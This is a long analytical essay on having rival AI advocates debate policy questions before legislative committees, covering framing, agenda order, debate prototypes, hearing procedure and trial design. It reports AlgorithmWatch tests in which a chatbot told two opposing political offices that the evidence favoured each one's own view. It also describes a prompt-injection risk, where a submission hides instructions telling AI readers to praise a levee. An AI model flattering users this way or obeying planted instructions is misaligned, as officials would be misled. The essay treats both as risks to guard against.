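Citizens' assemblies usually have more members and consider broader questions. Ireland's 2016–2018 assembly had 99 randomly selected citizens, and a judge chaired it. Its members heard from medical and legal experts and from campaigners on both sides, then recommended that Ireland relax its abortion law. In 2018, voters removed the constitutional ban by about two to one. In the United Kingdom, six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met in 2020 to discuss how the country should reach net-zero emissions. These assemblies show that legislators will sometimes ask a lay panel for advice on a difficult subject. Nobody can score the panels' answers as right or wrong, however, because the central questions were largely about values.

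Panel members learn much of what they know from briefing papers and expert witnesses, so whoever chooses these has a great deal of power. In *Experts and evidence*, Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) studied three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. They warn that such panels can be highly susceptible to manipulation if organisers handle witnesses and evidence badly. They also say there is very little research on how organisers involve experts or why experts agree to take part.

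*Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reports that there is no detailed, transparent account of how organisers choose experts or the people who oversee the experts. It also reports that there are no targets or support for including experts from minority groups.

AI advocates would change this problem but not remove it. Staff could publish the name of each system, its full instructions and every document they gave it. No one can publish as complete a record of how a professor formed her views. But two AI systems would replace perhaps a dozen witnesses with different experience, such as a farmer who has watched the local river for fifty years.

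### What legislators use hearings for

Legislative committees already hear rival experts regularly. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, draws on records of 74,082 hearings in the United States Congress between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, about ten per hearing. The majority party usually chooses most of the witnesses. The same researchers' book, *Hearings on the Hill*, argues that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape the information legislators collect. A chair who expects a tight election has a reason to invite witnesses who will help her party.

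Members also use hearings to grandstand, or make speeches for an audience. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban and colleagues, uses transcripts from 1997 to 2018 to measure how much members grandstanded and how much they engaged analytically with the evidence. Members of both parties grandstanded more when questioning witnesses from universities and think tanks, especially think tanks, and especially in hearings on polarised issues. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less analytically, particularly with university researchers. Members whose constituents had less formal education also grandstanded more.

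This behaviour can be rational, since a member may have learned what she needs from her staff beforehand and use the hearing to tell voters where she stands, which is part of her job. But it makes a televised hearing a poor place for a debate between AI advisers, because a member who has just made a speech for the levee will find it hard to admit that the adviser arguing against it has the better evidence. Members could read or watch the debate in private, record their judgments, and hold the public hearing afterwards.

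AI witnesses might be more forthcoming than human ones. Ban, Park and You (2022) found that partisan incentives affect the amount and quality of the information government officials share with Congress. An AI system has no job to lose, so it has one less reason to withhold information, but members of Congress would still have the same incentives.

### Whether a panel could judge for an official

The people who judge experts in these institutions differ from a legislator or minister in ways that affect how well they can do it.

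| Who judges | Time for one question | Independence | Stake in the answer | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | Days or weeks | No tie to either side | Professional reputation | Lawyers and clerks, few scientists |
| Juror | The whole trial | Court screens for ties | Little | Other jurors |
| Oregon panellist | Five days | Selected to represent voters | Same as other voters | Moderators |
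| Assembly member | Several weekends | Randomly selected | Same as other citizens | Facilitators and advisers |
| Committee member | Often a few hours | Party, donors and past promises | Re-election | Personal and committee staff |
| Minister | Sometimes minutes | Loyalty to the government | Career and public blame | A whole department |

Among lay judges of experts, officials have the most help but the least time and independence. A lay panel could supply the time and independence they lack. Two dozen randomly selected residents of the state could spend five days on the levee debate, question both AI advocates and send aides to check the disputed facts. None of the residents would have promised to build the levee, and no party leader could punish them for changing their minds.

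The panel should not decide whether to build. Voters can remove a legislator who makes a bad decision but not a randomly selected panel, and a legislator who can blame a panel's verdict is harder to hold responsible. The panel could instead report on the facts, using the science court's three lists of what nobody disputes, what the panel has decided and what it could not settle. It could also give the vote on each finding, so that the committee knows to trust a 13–11 finding on the price of clay less than a 23–1 finding. Like Oregon's panels, it could set out the best arguments on each side to help the committee decide for itself who should pay.

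There is no direct evidence that such a panel would judge AI advocates more accurately than legislators or their aides. People who agree to give up five days may differ from those who refuse. Laypeople can also be misled by some of the same tricks as officials, such as a long list of claims, and they have no department to warn them. Staff could include such a panel when they test aides on old projects. If the panel did no better than the aides, its expense would be hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, though committee members might still trust it more because it owed nothing to the chair.

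A panel also takes weeks to recruit, so a minister who needs an answer tonight can't use one. It is better suited to decisions like the levee, which a committee can anticipate and which will affect the town for decades. The committee could still ignore the report or quote only the findings it liked. Publishing the whole report before the vote, as Oregon does, would make that harder. Members could also be required to explain in writing why they reject a finding, which would take them very little time.

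## Who frames the question

A lay panel could spend five days on the levee debate, reach the right verdict and still give the committee bad advice. Suppose the *motion*, the question the advocates argue, is whether the levee will cost closer to $400 million or $600 million. The panel correctly answers $400 million, and the committee builds the levee. But most of the damage in the town's last three floods came from blocked storm drains, which a levee would not clear. Neither advocate had a reason to mention the drains, because the motion was only about the levee's cost.

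Whoever frames a debate can word the motion, choose the options and the measure of success, and, if there are more than two options, decide the order in which they are paired. Each of these choices can change the result even if both advocates are honest and the judge makes no mistakes.

### How wording changes the answer

The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*. They asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Only 28% chose the gamble. Other students read about the same programs, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and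 a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of these students, 78% chose the gamble.

Many researchers have repeated the experiment, some of them with people who make policy.

| Who chose | Chose the gamble when told of lives saved | Chose the gamble when told of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 28% | 78% |
| 154 national politicians | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens of the same three countries | 36% | 71% |
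| World Bank and UK aid officials | 22% | 65% |
| Survey respondents in 42 countries | 34% | 63% |

The 42-country figures come from the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* finds that an effect of about this size is typical.

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. According to the study's supporting materials, the wording of a question changed the politicians' choices about as much as it changed citizens' choices. The politicians also stuck more closely than citizens to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo, so a motion to "keep the present embankment" may start with an advantage. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected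 Representatives*, found that wording also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States. Reminding them that they answered to voters made those who wanted re-election more willing to gamble, rather than more careful.

The wording of a question also sways officials who advise politicians, as Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found in *Biased Policy Professionals*. In a follow-up described in a World Bank brief, a small group of British aid officials answered similar questions alone and then in pairs. Discussion improved their answers to questions that had a right answer, but hardly changed the effect of wording on their choice between a sure thing and a gamble. The brief suggests this is because neither choice is wrong. Debate may have the same limit, since an advocate can't show that a preference for certainty is mistaken.

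Wording can also reverse a majority on an ordinary political question. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Behavioural Government*, a report on psychological biases among policymakers, describes a 2015 British poll in which 37% favoured "reducing the voting age from 18 to 16" and 56% opposed it. When pollsters asked instead about giving 16- and 17-year-olds the right to vote, 52% were in favour and 41% against. A committee considering a levee could similarly ask either whether the town should spend $400 million on it or whether the town should leave 3,000 homes unprotected.

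An opposing advocate can partly correct for this. In the disease problem, an opponent can point out that "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who will die. Earlier experiments mostly found that the effect disappeared when researchers described both options in full. However, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated one such experiment with 1,697 American adults and found that some effect remained. A committee should still require full descriptions, but it can't assume that they remove the effect.

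### Missing options and the measure of success

If the motion covers only whether to build a levee, the members can't vote for a buyout, even if an advocate mentions one, and nobody has worked out its cost. They may choose the levee only because the alternative on offer is to do nothing.

A false premise is harder to notice when both sides accept it. If both advocates rely on a consultant's report that wrongly blames the river for past floods, they will argue about the height of the levee and never mention the drains that caused them.

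The measure of success can decide the result even when the advocates agree on every number. Suppose the levee costs $400 million and prevents $450 million of damage, while the buyout costs $20 million and prevents $35 million. The levee leaves the town $50 million better off and the buyout only $15 million. But the buyout prevents $1.75 of damage per dollar spent, compared with $1.13 for the levee. The first comparison makes more sense if the town can easily afford either project, and the second if money is short. If the motion specifies one measure, the advocates may never discuss whether it is the right one.

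A measure can also leave out something that later matters. The Behavioural Insights Team gives the example of eighteenth-century German officials who replanted forests in regular patterns to produce as much timber as possible. The first generation of trees did very well, but the second grew disastrously badly because the new layout had destroyed the ecosystem that fed the trees. Two advocates debating which layout would yield the most timber in the first generation could have correctly chosen this one, even though it later ruined the forest.

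### Two climate assemblies with different questions

Citizens' assemblies show how choices about framing work in practice. In *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*, Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) compared Climate Assembly UK with a French convention of 150 citizens that President Macron commissioned in 2019.

Parliamentary committees set the British assembly's question, which fixed 2050 as the date for reaching net zero. The French convention was largely a response to the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a rise in the carbon tax. A civil society group negotiated its question with the government, which was how to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030 "in the spirit of social justice". The reference to social justice added a second measure of success, and "at least" let members propose larger cuts. The French members recommended a law against ecocide and extensive regulation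 of advertising. But the wording did not control everything, since British members also made fairness a priority without being told to.

Experts chose most of the options in Britain. For land travel, members ranked three policy packages and split evenly between two of them. The final report combined the two, recommending a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a cut in car use of 2–5% per decade. It left out the third package, which would have cut car use by 10% per decade. Because members had to rank whole packages, nobody can tell which individual policies they liked. The French convention had a similar problem because its members had to vote on blocks of proposals in the final session.

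British members could suggest additions in their last session, and the assembly supported 39 of them. Members received no further evidence about these ideas, most of which repeated earlier points. Two proposals to reach net zero before 2050 failed to win a majority, but this is weak evidence that informed citizens opposed an earlier date, because nobody had presented the case for one.

French members had much more control, and some used it to narrow the debate. After they objected, the organisers dropped a planned discussion of the carbon tax. Citizens can therefore keep an option out of the debate as effectively as experts can, especially an unpopular one.

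Demski and colleagues observed the assemblies rather than running an experiment, and they say they favour public participation. The French members also supported climate policy more than the French public did, which may explain some of their bolder proposals. But Pfeffer, in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, also concludes that organisers have substantial power because their choice of issues and framing favours some solutions over others.

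### How the order of debates can pick the winner

With three options, a committee might hold a debate between two of them and then have the winner face the third. This seems fair, but the order can decide the result. Suppose three members rank the options as follows:

- The first prefers the levee, then the buyout, then repairing the old embankment.
- The second prefers the buyout, then the repair, then the levee.
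- The third prefers the repair, then the levee, then the buyout.

The levee beats the buyout by two votes to one, the buyout beats the repair, and the repair beats the levee. This cycle is called the Condorcet paradox, and any option can win if the chair puts the votes in the right order.

| First debate | Winner then faces | Final winner | Final winner if members plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levee or buyout | Repair | Repair | Buyout |
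| Buyout or repair | Levee | Levee | Repair |
| Repair or levee | Buyout | Buyout | Levee |

If members vote for the option they prefer in each debate, the option that enters last wins. But members may plan ahead. In the first order, the member who likes the levee best can see that it would lose to the repair, which she likes least. She therefore votes for the buyout in the first debate, and the buyout then beats the repair. When members plan ahead, the chair needs a different order to get a given result, but she can still get any result she wants.

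This works only when preferences form a circle. If one option would beat each of the others, it wins in every order. When three members rank three options at random, a circle occurs one time in eighteen, and for large groups about 9% of the time. Real preferences aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide. The order doesn't affect the choice of a minister who decides alone and ranks the options consistently. A circle also can't arise over a question of fact, such as the levee's cost, as long as each judge's answers are consistent and the judges agree.

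A committee can protect itself by holding all three two-way debates, one more than before. If each option wins one debate and loses one, members will know that the order would have decided the matter. They will still need another way to choose, because the rankings in this example favor no option over the others.

### When a chatbot frames the question first

An official may have consulted a chatbot long before she calls a debate. In 2026, AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* examined how chatbots might influence officials in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. He said he gives a chatbot his rough ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, and usually repeats this four or five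 times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with prompts like those officials might write. In one, a chatbot answered emails from the offices of two politicians preparing for a hearing on AI regulation. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that it favoured caution, stating medium confidence each time.

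The emails named different politicians, but the first also said that its office supported strong regulation, while the second raised worries about it. The instructions told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test therefore can't show which of these caused the reversal. AlgorithmWatch stresses that similar changes often had no such effect, and it did not try to measure how common the problem is. Still, an official who already leans towards a levee could get a list of options that suits her view and not notice.

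In another test, the researchers changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. A chatbot rated its strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university institute and 0.58 when it came from a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power. Many people would conclude the opposite, since an argument that persuades a long-standing opponent may be unusually strong. Officials are unlikely to anticipate such an effect, so AlgorithmWatch supports guidance telling them to try several prompts. For the levee, staff could ask for a list of options once as a supporter, once as an opponent and once without stating a view, then combine the lists.

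### Who could frame the debate

The official who needs the advice has the best claim to choose the question. She knows which decision she has to make, and voters can hold her responsible for it. But she may choose a motion that her preferred option is bound to win, and a chatbot may have influenced her choice.

Opposition members have the strongest reason to look for loaded words and missing options. They also have a reason to choose a motion that embarrasses the government, and the majority may then ignore the result. They are probably more useful as critics of a motion someone else wrote than as sole authors of their own.

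A non-partisan legislative office, such as the one that estimates the cost of bills for the United States Congress, has no direct stake in the levee. It can use the same measures from one project to the next, which makes it harder to choose a measure to suit the result. But the experiments with aid officials suggest that framing can influence professional staff too, and the British assembly's experts narrowed its options, apparently without wishing to favour one side. Such an office may also prefer familiar options to politically awkward ones.

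A lay panel could bring in concerns that officials overlook, such as whether elderly residents could bear to leave their homes. But a panel is slow, and somebody has to frame its own task. Saintraint (2026) argues in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, a study of Irish assemblies, that decisions about how an assembly is governed, including its remit, shape everything that follows. Handing the question to a panel therefore moves part of the power to whoever organises the panel.

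The AI advocates could also propose motions and options in a preliminary round. This would take minutes and could show where they disagree. But each would have a reason to propose a motion it can win, and systems that make the same mistakes may leave out the same options.

The non-partisan office seems the best choice to write the first draft of the question, once the official has said what she needs to decide. The others can then try to improve it.

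### A right to challenge the motion

The committee could let any side challenge the motion and add an option before the debate begins. This would work well when the motion omits an option that somebody has thought of. For example, the opposition could add the buyout, and staff would estimate its cost. The new option needs the same preparation as the levee, or members may reject it for lack of evidence, as may have happened with the earlier net-zero dates in Britain.

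The rule is less effective against a false premise. If neither advocate doubts that the river caused the floods, neither will challenge the motion. People outside the debate, such as residents and the engineer who maintains the drains, should therefore also have the right to object.

Challenges to the wording are easy to make but hard to settle by experiment. Staff could give two versions of the motion to separate groups and compare the verdicts. About twenty people in each group would probably be enough to detect a difference as large as the one among politicians in the disease problem, but detecting one as large as that in the voting-age poll would take about 170. Showing every member both versions would be simpler. If the dispute is about the measure of success, staff can report the results under each measure and let the members decide which matters more.

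Adding options can make the problem of order worse. If the committee of three considers only the levee and the repair, the repair wins by two votes to one. The levee's supporter could add the buyout, which she does not expect to win, and ask for it to face the repair first. If members vote for what they prefer in each debate, the buyout eliminates the repair and then loses to the levee.

Holding every two-way debate would expose this tactic, but three options require 3 debates, five options require 10, and ten options require 45. A limit of one new option per side would keep the number manageable. Sides should be able to add options but not remove them. Otherwise they could drop an unpopular one, as happened to the carbon tax in France.

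Someone also has to reject challenges that serve only to delay the vote. If the chair does this, she regains much of the control that the rule takes from her, so the non-partisan office or a neutral manager of the kind George proposed should do it instead.

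## How a hearing with rival AI advocates could be run

Someone other than the person who wrote the motion has to run the debate, and most parliaments already have some of the tools. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, brought together officials from 23 of them in Rome in May 2026. Its summary of the meeting, *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), includes preliminary data showing that 88% of parliaments now report using AI.

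### What parliaments do now

Little of parliaments' use of AI involves weighing policy advice. COSAC, a conference of parliamentary committees on European Union affairs, surveyed chambers across the EU for its *45th Bi-annual Report*. Of the 30 chambers that said what their AI tools are for, 18 named drafting or summarising documents and only five named analysing bills. Accuracy or reliability was a main concern for 26 of the 33 chambers that answered a question about risks. Only seven of 36 had given AI training to members as well as staff.

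Much of the use is also unofficial. Officials at the Rome meeting described "shadow AI", where staff and members use personal accounts or tools their parliament hasn't approved. Some members buy AI tools with their parliamentary allowances. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a program to recognise AI writing and found steadily more of it since 2022 in British written statements and Swedish motions. A committee may therefore already be getting AI advice about a levee through its members' papers, without knowing which system wrote it.

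The European Parliament wants to move its AI use onto its own platform. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* that about 2,100 people there, roughly a fifth of the staff, use AI every day. In July 2026, several committee chairs complained about AI-drafted amendments, some of which cited laws that do not exist. The Parliament was then testing a platform with models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The platform is meant to keep draft laws out of public chatbots, but it would also make it easy to have two companies' models argue opposite sides of a question.

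### Three prototypes

Researchers have built systems that debate policy, though not for a committee that has to reach a verdict. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which AI models play the people a policy would affect. For the levee, these might include a farmer whose fields it would cut off and a family living by the river. Each persona makes a proposal and the others object. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if nobody answers it. If the personas still disagree at the end, the system reports the disagreement as a result and assesses each proposal under several sets of values.

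Mayoral-Macau and colleagues ran KITA AI on new policy questions, past debates and altered versions of past debates. They give no figures for how well it did, and they warn that its output is no substitute for consulting the public. A committee should be careful about copying the rule on unanswered objections, since an advocate that makes forty objections will probably win a few only because they went unanswered.

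*OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an official join the argument herself. She enters a claim and chooses personas to discuss it with, including a devil's advocate that only attacks. An AI model gives each persona's argument a starting strength between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines these strengths. Under one of the available formulas, a claim that starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument of 0.8 and one opposing argument of 0.6 ends at 0.6. Adding a second supporting argument of 0.5 raises it to 0.65.

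The user can see exactly why the score changed, which she can't do with a chatbot's verdict. But the starting strengths still come from an AI model, and a side can gain by adding mediocre arguments. The formulas guarantee that whatever the user adds moves the result in the direction she intends, which helps a chair who has already made up her mind as much as someone correcting a mistake. The paper reports no test with users.

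DeepDebater is the only one of the three with measured results. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built to compete in American student debating, with eight speeches and cross-examination. It must support every substantive claim with a quotation from a collection of more than three million. In 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases, an AI judge gave it 17 wins, and two other AI judges gave similar results. Five debate coaches gave three of its arguments an average quality rating of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for three written by people.

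These results measure persuasion. DeepDebater won nine of ten rounds when it opposed a plan and eight of ten when it proposed one, so its skill probably mattered more than which side was right. None of the three projects tested whether using such a system helps officials reach more accurate conclusions.

### Where AI advisers would fit in an assembly

Špecián describes an assembly that consults experts, deliberates and then votes. AI systems would replace the human experts, and only people would deliberate and vote. Human experts are scarce, so representatives usually hear them together or read one report written for everybody. With AI advisers, each representative could ask her own questions at any hour. Špecián expects this to make representatives' judgments more independent, so that their individual mistakes cancel out when they vote.

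Mistakes will not cancel out if everyone consults the same model, or models with the same blind spots. Špecián suggests asking several models trained on different data and treating disagreement between them as a warning. He would also train representatives to write good questions and assess the answers. His argument is philosophical, and he calls for experiments that compare human and AI experts in simulated assemblies.

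### A hearing on the levee bill

Suppose a committee has 20 members and three weeks before it votes on a levee bill. Staff first decide whether any part of the bill suits a debate. The question should have a right answer that members cannot work out for themselves, and disputes about it should come down to claims an aide can check. The question of what the levee will cost meets both conditions, but the question of who should pay for it fails the first. Staff should already have tested, on old projects, whether an AI critic finds errors that aides miss.

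The analysis puts the levee's benefits at $450 million, so the levee is not worth building if it costs more than that. The non-partisan office therefore drafts the motion "The levee will cost more than $450 million", which any side may challenge. A yes-or-no motion also ensures that one side is right, whereas two competing estimates could both be wrong.

Each member then writes down privately whether she thinks the motion is true and how confident she is. Without this record, nobody could tell whether the debate had changed anyone's mind. Only the clerk sees the answers, so no member has to defend hers later. Staff also ask both AI systems for their own answers before assigning sides, because a side assigned by coin toss doesn't show what the system would answer on its own. They keep the systems' answers sealed until the first vote, so that members judge the arguments first.

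A coin toss decides which system argues for the motion. Ten members judge that debate, and the other ten judge a second debate with the sides swapped, because a more skilful system may win from either side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* told advocates that winning was their main objective and forbade them to concede. The committee could instead require each advocate to keep defending its side but let it concede individual points, so that members don't have to read about claims that have already failed.

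The advocates submit opening cases of up to 600 words simultaneously, so that neither can adapt to the other's. Every factual claim comes with a quotation and a page number, as in DeepDebater, and staff confirm that the quotation is real. Each advocate then writes two replies of up to 300 words, and members can send in questions that the clerk puts to both sides. The word limits stop either advocate from making more claims than the other can answer, and keep the exchange to about 2,400 words plus the answers to questions, which a member can read in a quarter of an hour.

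Each advocate then names the one step it thinks the answer depends on and says what finding would prove it wrong about that step. The staff can then look into those steps instead of a whole 300-page analysis. The advocate for the motion might name the $3 million allowance for strengthening the ground and agree to drop the point if drilling records show firm clay along the whole bank. Its opponent might name the price of clay from the reopened quarry. An advocate that cannot choose one step should say so and list the estimates it doubts most.

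Aides check the named steps, if possible without knowing which side each answer would help. For each step, they report whether the evidence confirms it, contradicts it or leaves it open. They also check three points on which the advocates agree, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes and neither advocate will question these points.

The members then vote privately and rate their confidence before talking to one another, because discussion made people in the technology experiment more confident but no more accurate. Next, the clerk opens the AI systems' original answers, and the members discuss the whole case and vote again. Both votes go into the record.

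Members can also vote "not settled", which is better than forcing a guess about a $400 million project. The committee has to choose in advance what counts as a finding, which might be the same answer from at least seven of the ten members in each group. If every member were guessing, the two groups would meet this standard about 6% of the time. If each member were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the committee would reach a correct finding in 42% of hearings, almost never a wrong one, and no finding in the other 58%. A lower threshold would settle more questions and get more of them wrong. After a "not settled" result, the committee could pay for test drilling before it votes on the bill.

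### What goes into the record

Finally, the clerk publishes the motion, the transcripts, the aides' findings and the votes, along with the instructions and documents each system received. Outsiders can then look for errors that everyone in the hearing missed. The IPU, in guidelines quoted by Suvanto and colleagues, already asks parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. Labels matter because people did little better than chance at recognising AI text in most of the studies that Suvanto and colleagues cite.

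The version also matters because the committee may be unable to run it again. The provider of a model used by one parliament represented in Rome had just switched it off, and the parliament had to find and test a replacement at short notice. A committee should have a spare system ready and should not assume that test results for one version apply to the next.

Members should add their own reasons in writing, including which findings they accepted and how much weight they gave to safety, cost and farmland. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, reports that Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires every institutional document to carry a colour-coded declaration of how far AI was involved, and bars anyone from citing a fully automated document as an official source. A debate between two AI systems might well count as fully automated. The committee would then have to justify its decision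 with reasons that members had written themselves, which seems right in any country.

### Staff time and cheaper alternatives

Nobody has held such a hearing, so the hours in the table are rough guesses. They apply only if staff have already tested the systems. The last column shows which steps have some evidence behind them and which are based only on judgment.

| Step | Staff hours | Support |
|---|---|---|
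| Choose and word the motion | 8 | Experiments with AI judges, studies of framing |
| Record members' views | 2 | Judgment alone |
| Assign sides and hold both debates | 6 | Experiments on unequal advocates, mostly with AI judges |
| Exchange short cases with checked quotations | 6 | Experiments with human judges |
| Name the decisive step | 1 | Proofs about idealised debates |
| Check that step and three agreed points | 16 | Experiments with AI judges |
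| Vote before discussion | 2 | One experiment with human judges |
| Allow "not settled" | 1 | Judgment alone |
| Publish the transcript and reasons | 8 | Judgment alone |

The total is 50 hours, a little more than one person's working week. If each of the 20 members spends two hours on the hearing, that adds another 40 hours. Checking takes the most staff time, and staff should be least willing to cut it.

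A single critique would take much less time, perhaps ten hours in all. One AI system writes the analysis, another lists its errors, and an aide checks the most serious ones. This might be almost as useful, since the critic's first statement brought almost all the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. But a critic told to attack may invent flaws, and the members would hear no reply.

The committee could also hire an engineer, who can walk along the riverbank and may know things that aren't in any document. At $200 an hour, a 40-hour review would cost $8,000, or 0.002% of the price of the levee. For a project this large, the committee should pay for the review whether or not it holds a hearing. A hearing is more useful if engineers disagree, if the only engineers available work for the builder, or if the committee faces dozens of smaller decisions and can't hire an expert for each.

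According to Rey, Mark Egge, a speaker at a conference of American state legislatures, argues that human review should increase with the stakes. On that principle, a committee could normally seek a single critique of an AI analysis. It would hold a full hearing if the critique raised a serious dispute that the committee's aides could not resolve, and if a wrong answer would have major consequences.

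### Secret papers and urgent decisions

Some hearings will involve papers that the committee can't publish, such as builders' confidential bids. The IPU summary warns that an AI tool with access to unpublished committee material could include that material in other documents. It suggests labelling the files that the tool should ignore, though this works only if staff apply the labels consistently.

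The choice of models affects secrecy too. *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* (2026), an article in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, reports that the European Parliament's test platform includes open models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, but reaches ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet through external calls. A legislature can run open models on its own servers without sending confidential text to an outside company. These models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones and may miss more errors, so staff should test them separately. The committee could give the full transcript to an auditor straight away and publish it after signing the building contract.

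Another risk is that an outside document, such as a builder's submission, might contain hidden instructions for any AI system reading it to praise the levee. Officials in Rome listed this attack, called *prompt injection*, among the dangers of AI systems that act on their own. Both advocates would read the same file, so using a second vendor gives only partial protection. Staff should convert submissions to plain text and check them for instructions before either system reads them.

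There may also be no time for a hearing. If a river is rising and a minister has to decide tonight whether to evacuate a town, two AI systems could answer separately and each name the weakest point in the other's answer. An aide would then call someone who can check the disputed point, such as the engineer on duty at the river gauge. The minister should insist on that call even if she has to skip every other step, because the AI systems may be using old information. If the answer is still unclear, she should choose the option that would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong, which is probably to evacuate.

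A committee can prepare for such decisions by holding the full hearing in dry weather. The motion could be about how high the river must rise before the old embankment is likely to fail. The minister could then compare the gauge with a tested figure and would not need to judge a debate at midnight.

### A trial on finished projects

A legislature could test whether the hearing is worth 50 hours of staff time. Aides would judge whether finished public works had cost more than a stated amount. One group would read an ordinary AI report on each project, a second would read the report and a single critique, and a third would take part in hearings. If the budget allowed, a fourth would read an engineer's review.

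Suppose aides are right 60% of the time with the report alone and 75% of the time after a hearing. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call the *power* of a trial. They also accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of judgments needed in each group is then approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

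The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last one is the difference the trial has to detect. Each group therefore needs about 150 independent judgments.

Judgments by the same aide are not fully independent, because some aides are better than others. If each aide judges five projects and the correlation between her results is 0.1, each group needs 40% more judgments, or 210 judgments by 42 aides. A trial with three groups would need 126 aides. Few legislatures could spare so many, but several could share the work, perhaps through the IPU group that met in Rome.

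A difference of 15 points is also optimistic. In the experiments with human judges where debate did better than a single adviser, the gap was about nine or ten points. A trial would need about 350 independent judgments per group to distinguish 60% from 70%. With 150 per group, it would miss the difference more than half the time. The gap could be even smaller in this trial, because an ordinary AI report is usually more reliable than the single advisers in most of those experiments. If a trial with 150 judgments per group found no difference, that would therefore not prove that hearings are useless.

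The hearings would take the most staff time. If three aides in each group judged each project, 210 judgments per group would require 70 projects. At 50 staff hours each, 70 hearings would take 3,500 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Staff could save time by looking up disputed facts in the project files, and they could start with ten projects to see whether the procedure works. Every group should judge the same projects, so no group gets an easier set. Answers about the same project will still tend to be right or wrong together, which is a reason to use many projects with a few judges each instead of a few projects with many.

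### When the models already know the answer

Finished projects have known costs, but those costs may be in the AI systems' training data. If a bridge's overspending made the news, the training data probably included the coverage. The advocate on the correct side would then argue using information that nobody would have about a future project, making the hearing look more useful than it is. An ordinary AI report would have the same advantage, so the trial could also underestimate how much a hearing adds. Nobody could tell from the results alone which of these had happened.

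Staff can first ask each system what a project finally cost, without giving it any documents, and drop any project whose cost a system gets right. This will not catch everything, since a model may fail to give a figure when asked directly but still be biased towards the right answer. Small local works are safer, because their final bills may exist only in a council's files. Projects that finished after the models' training ended are also safer, provided the systems cannot search the web.

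KITA AI offers two other methods. For past debates, it limits web searches to dates before the debate ended, which keeps out later news but does not remove what the model learned in training. It can also change the facts of a past case and check whether its proposals change with them. For example, staff could double the length of a levee in the documents and see whether the advocates still argue from the real project's cost. This can reveal memorised answers, but it cannot measure the advocates' accuracy because an altered project has no true final cost.

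The best questions for a trial are ones whose answers are unknown now but will be known soon. For example, when a town invites bids for a new road, aides could judge whether the lowest bid will exceed the official estimate. The answer will be known within weeks, and it can't be in any model's training data. Bids can differ from final costs, and a legislature might need a year or more to collect enough of them. But it could run these hearings on decisions it has to make anyway, and score each one when the bids are opened.
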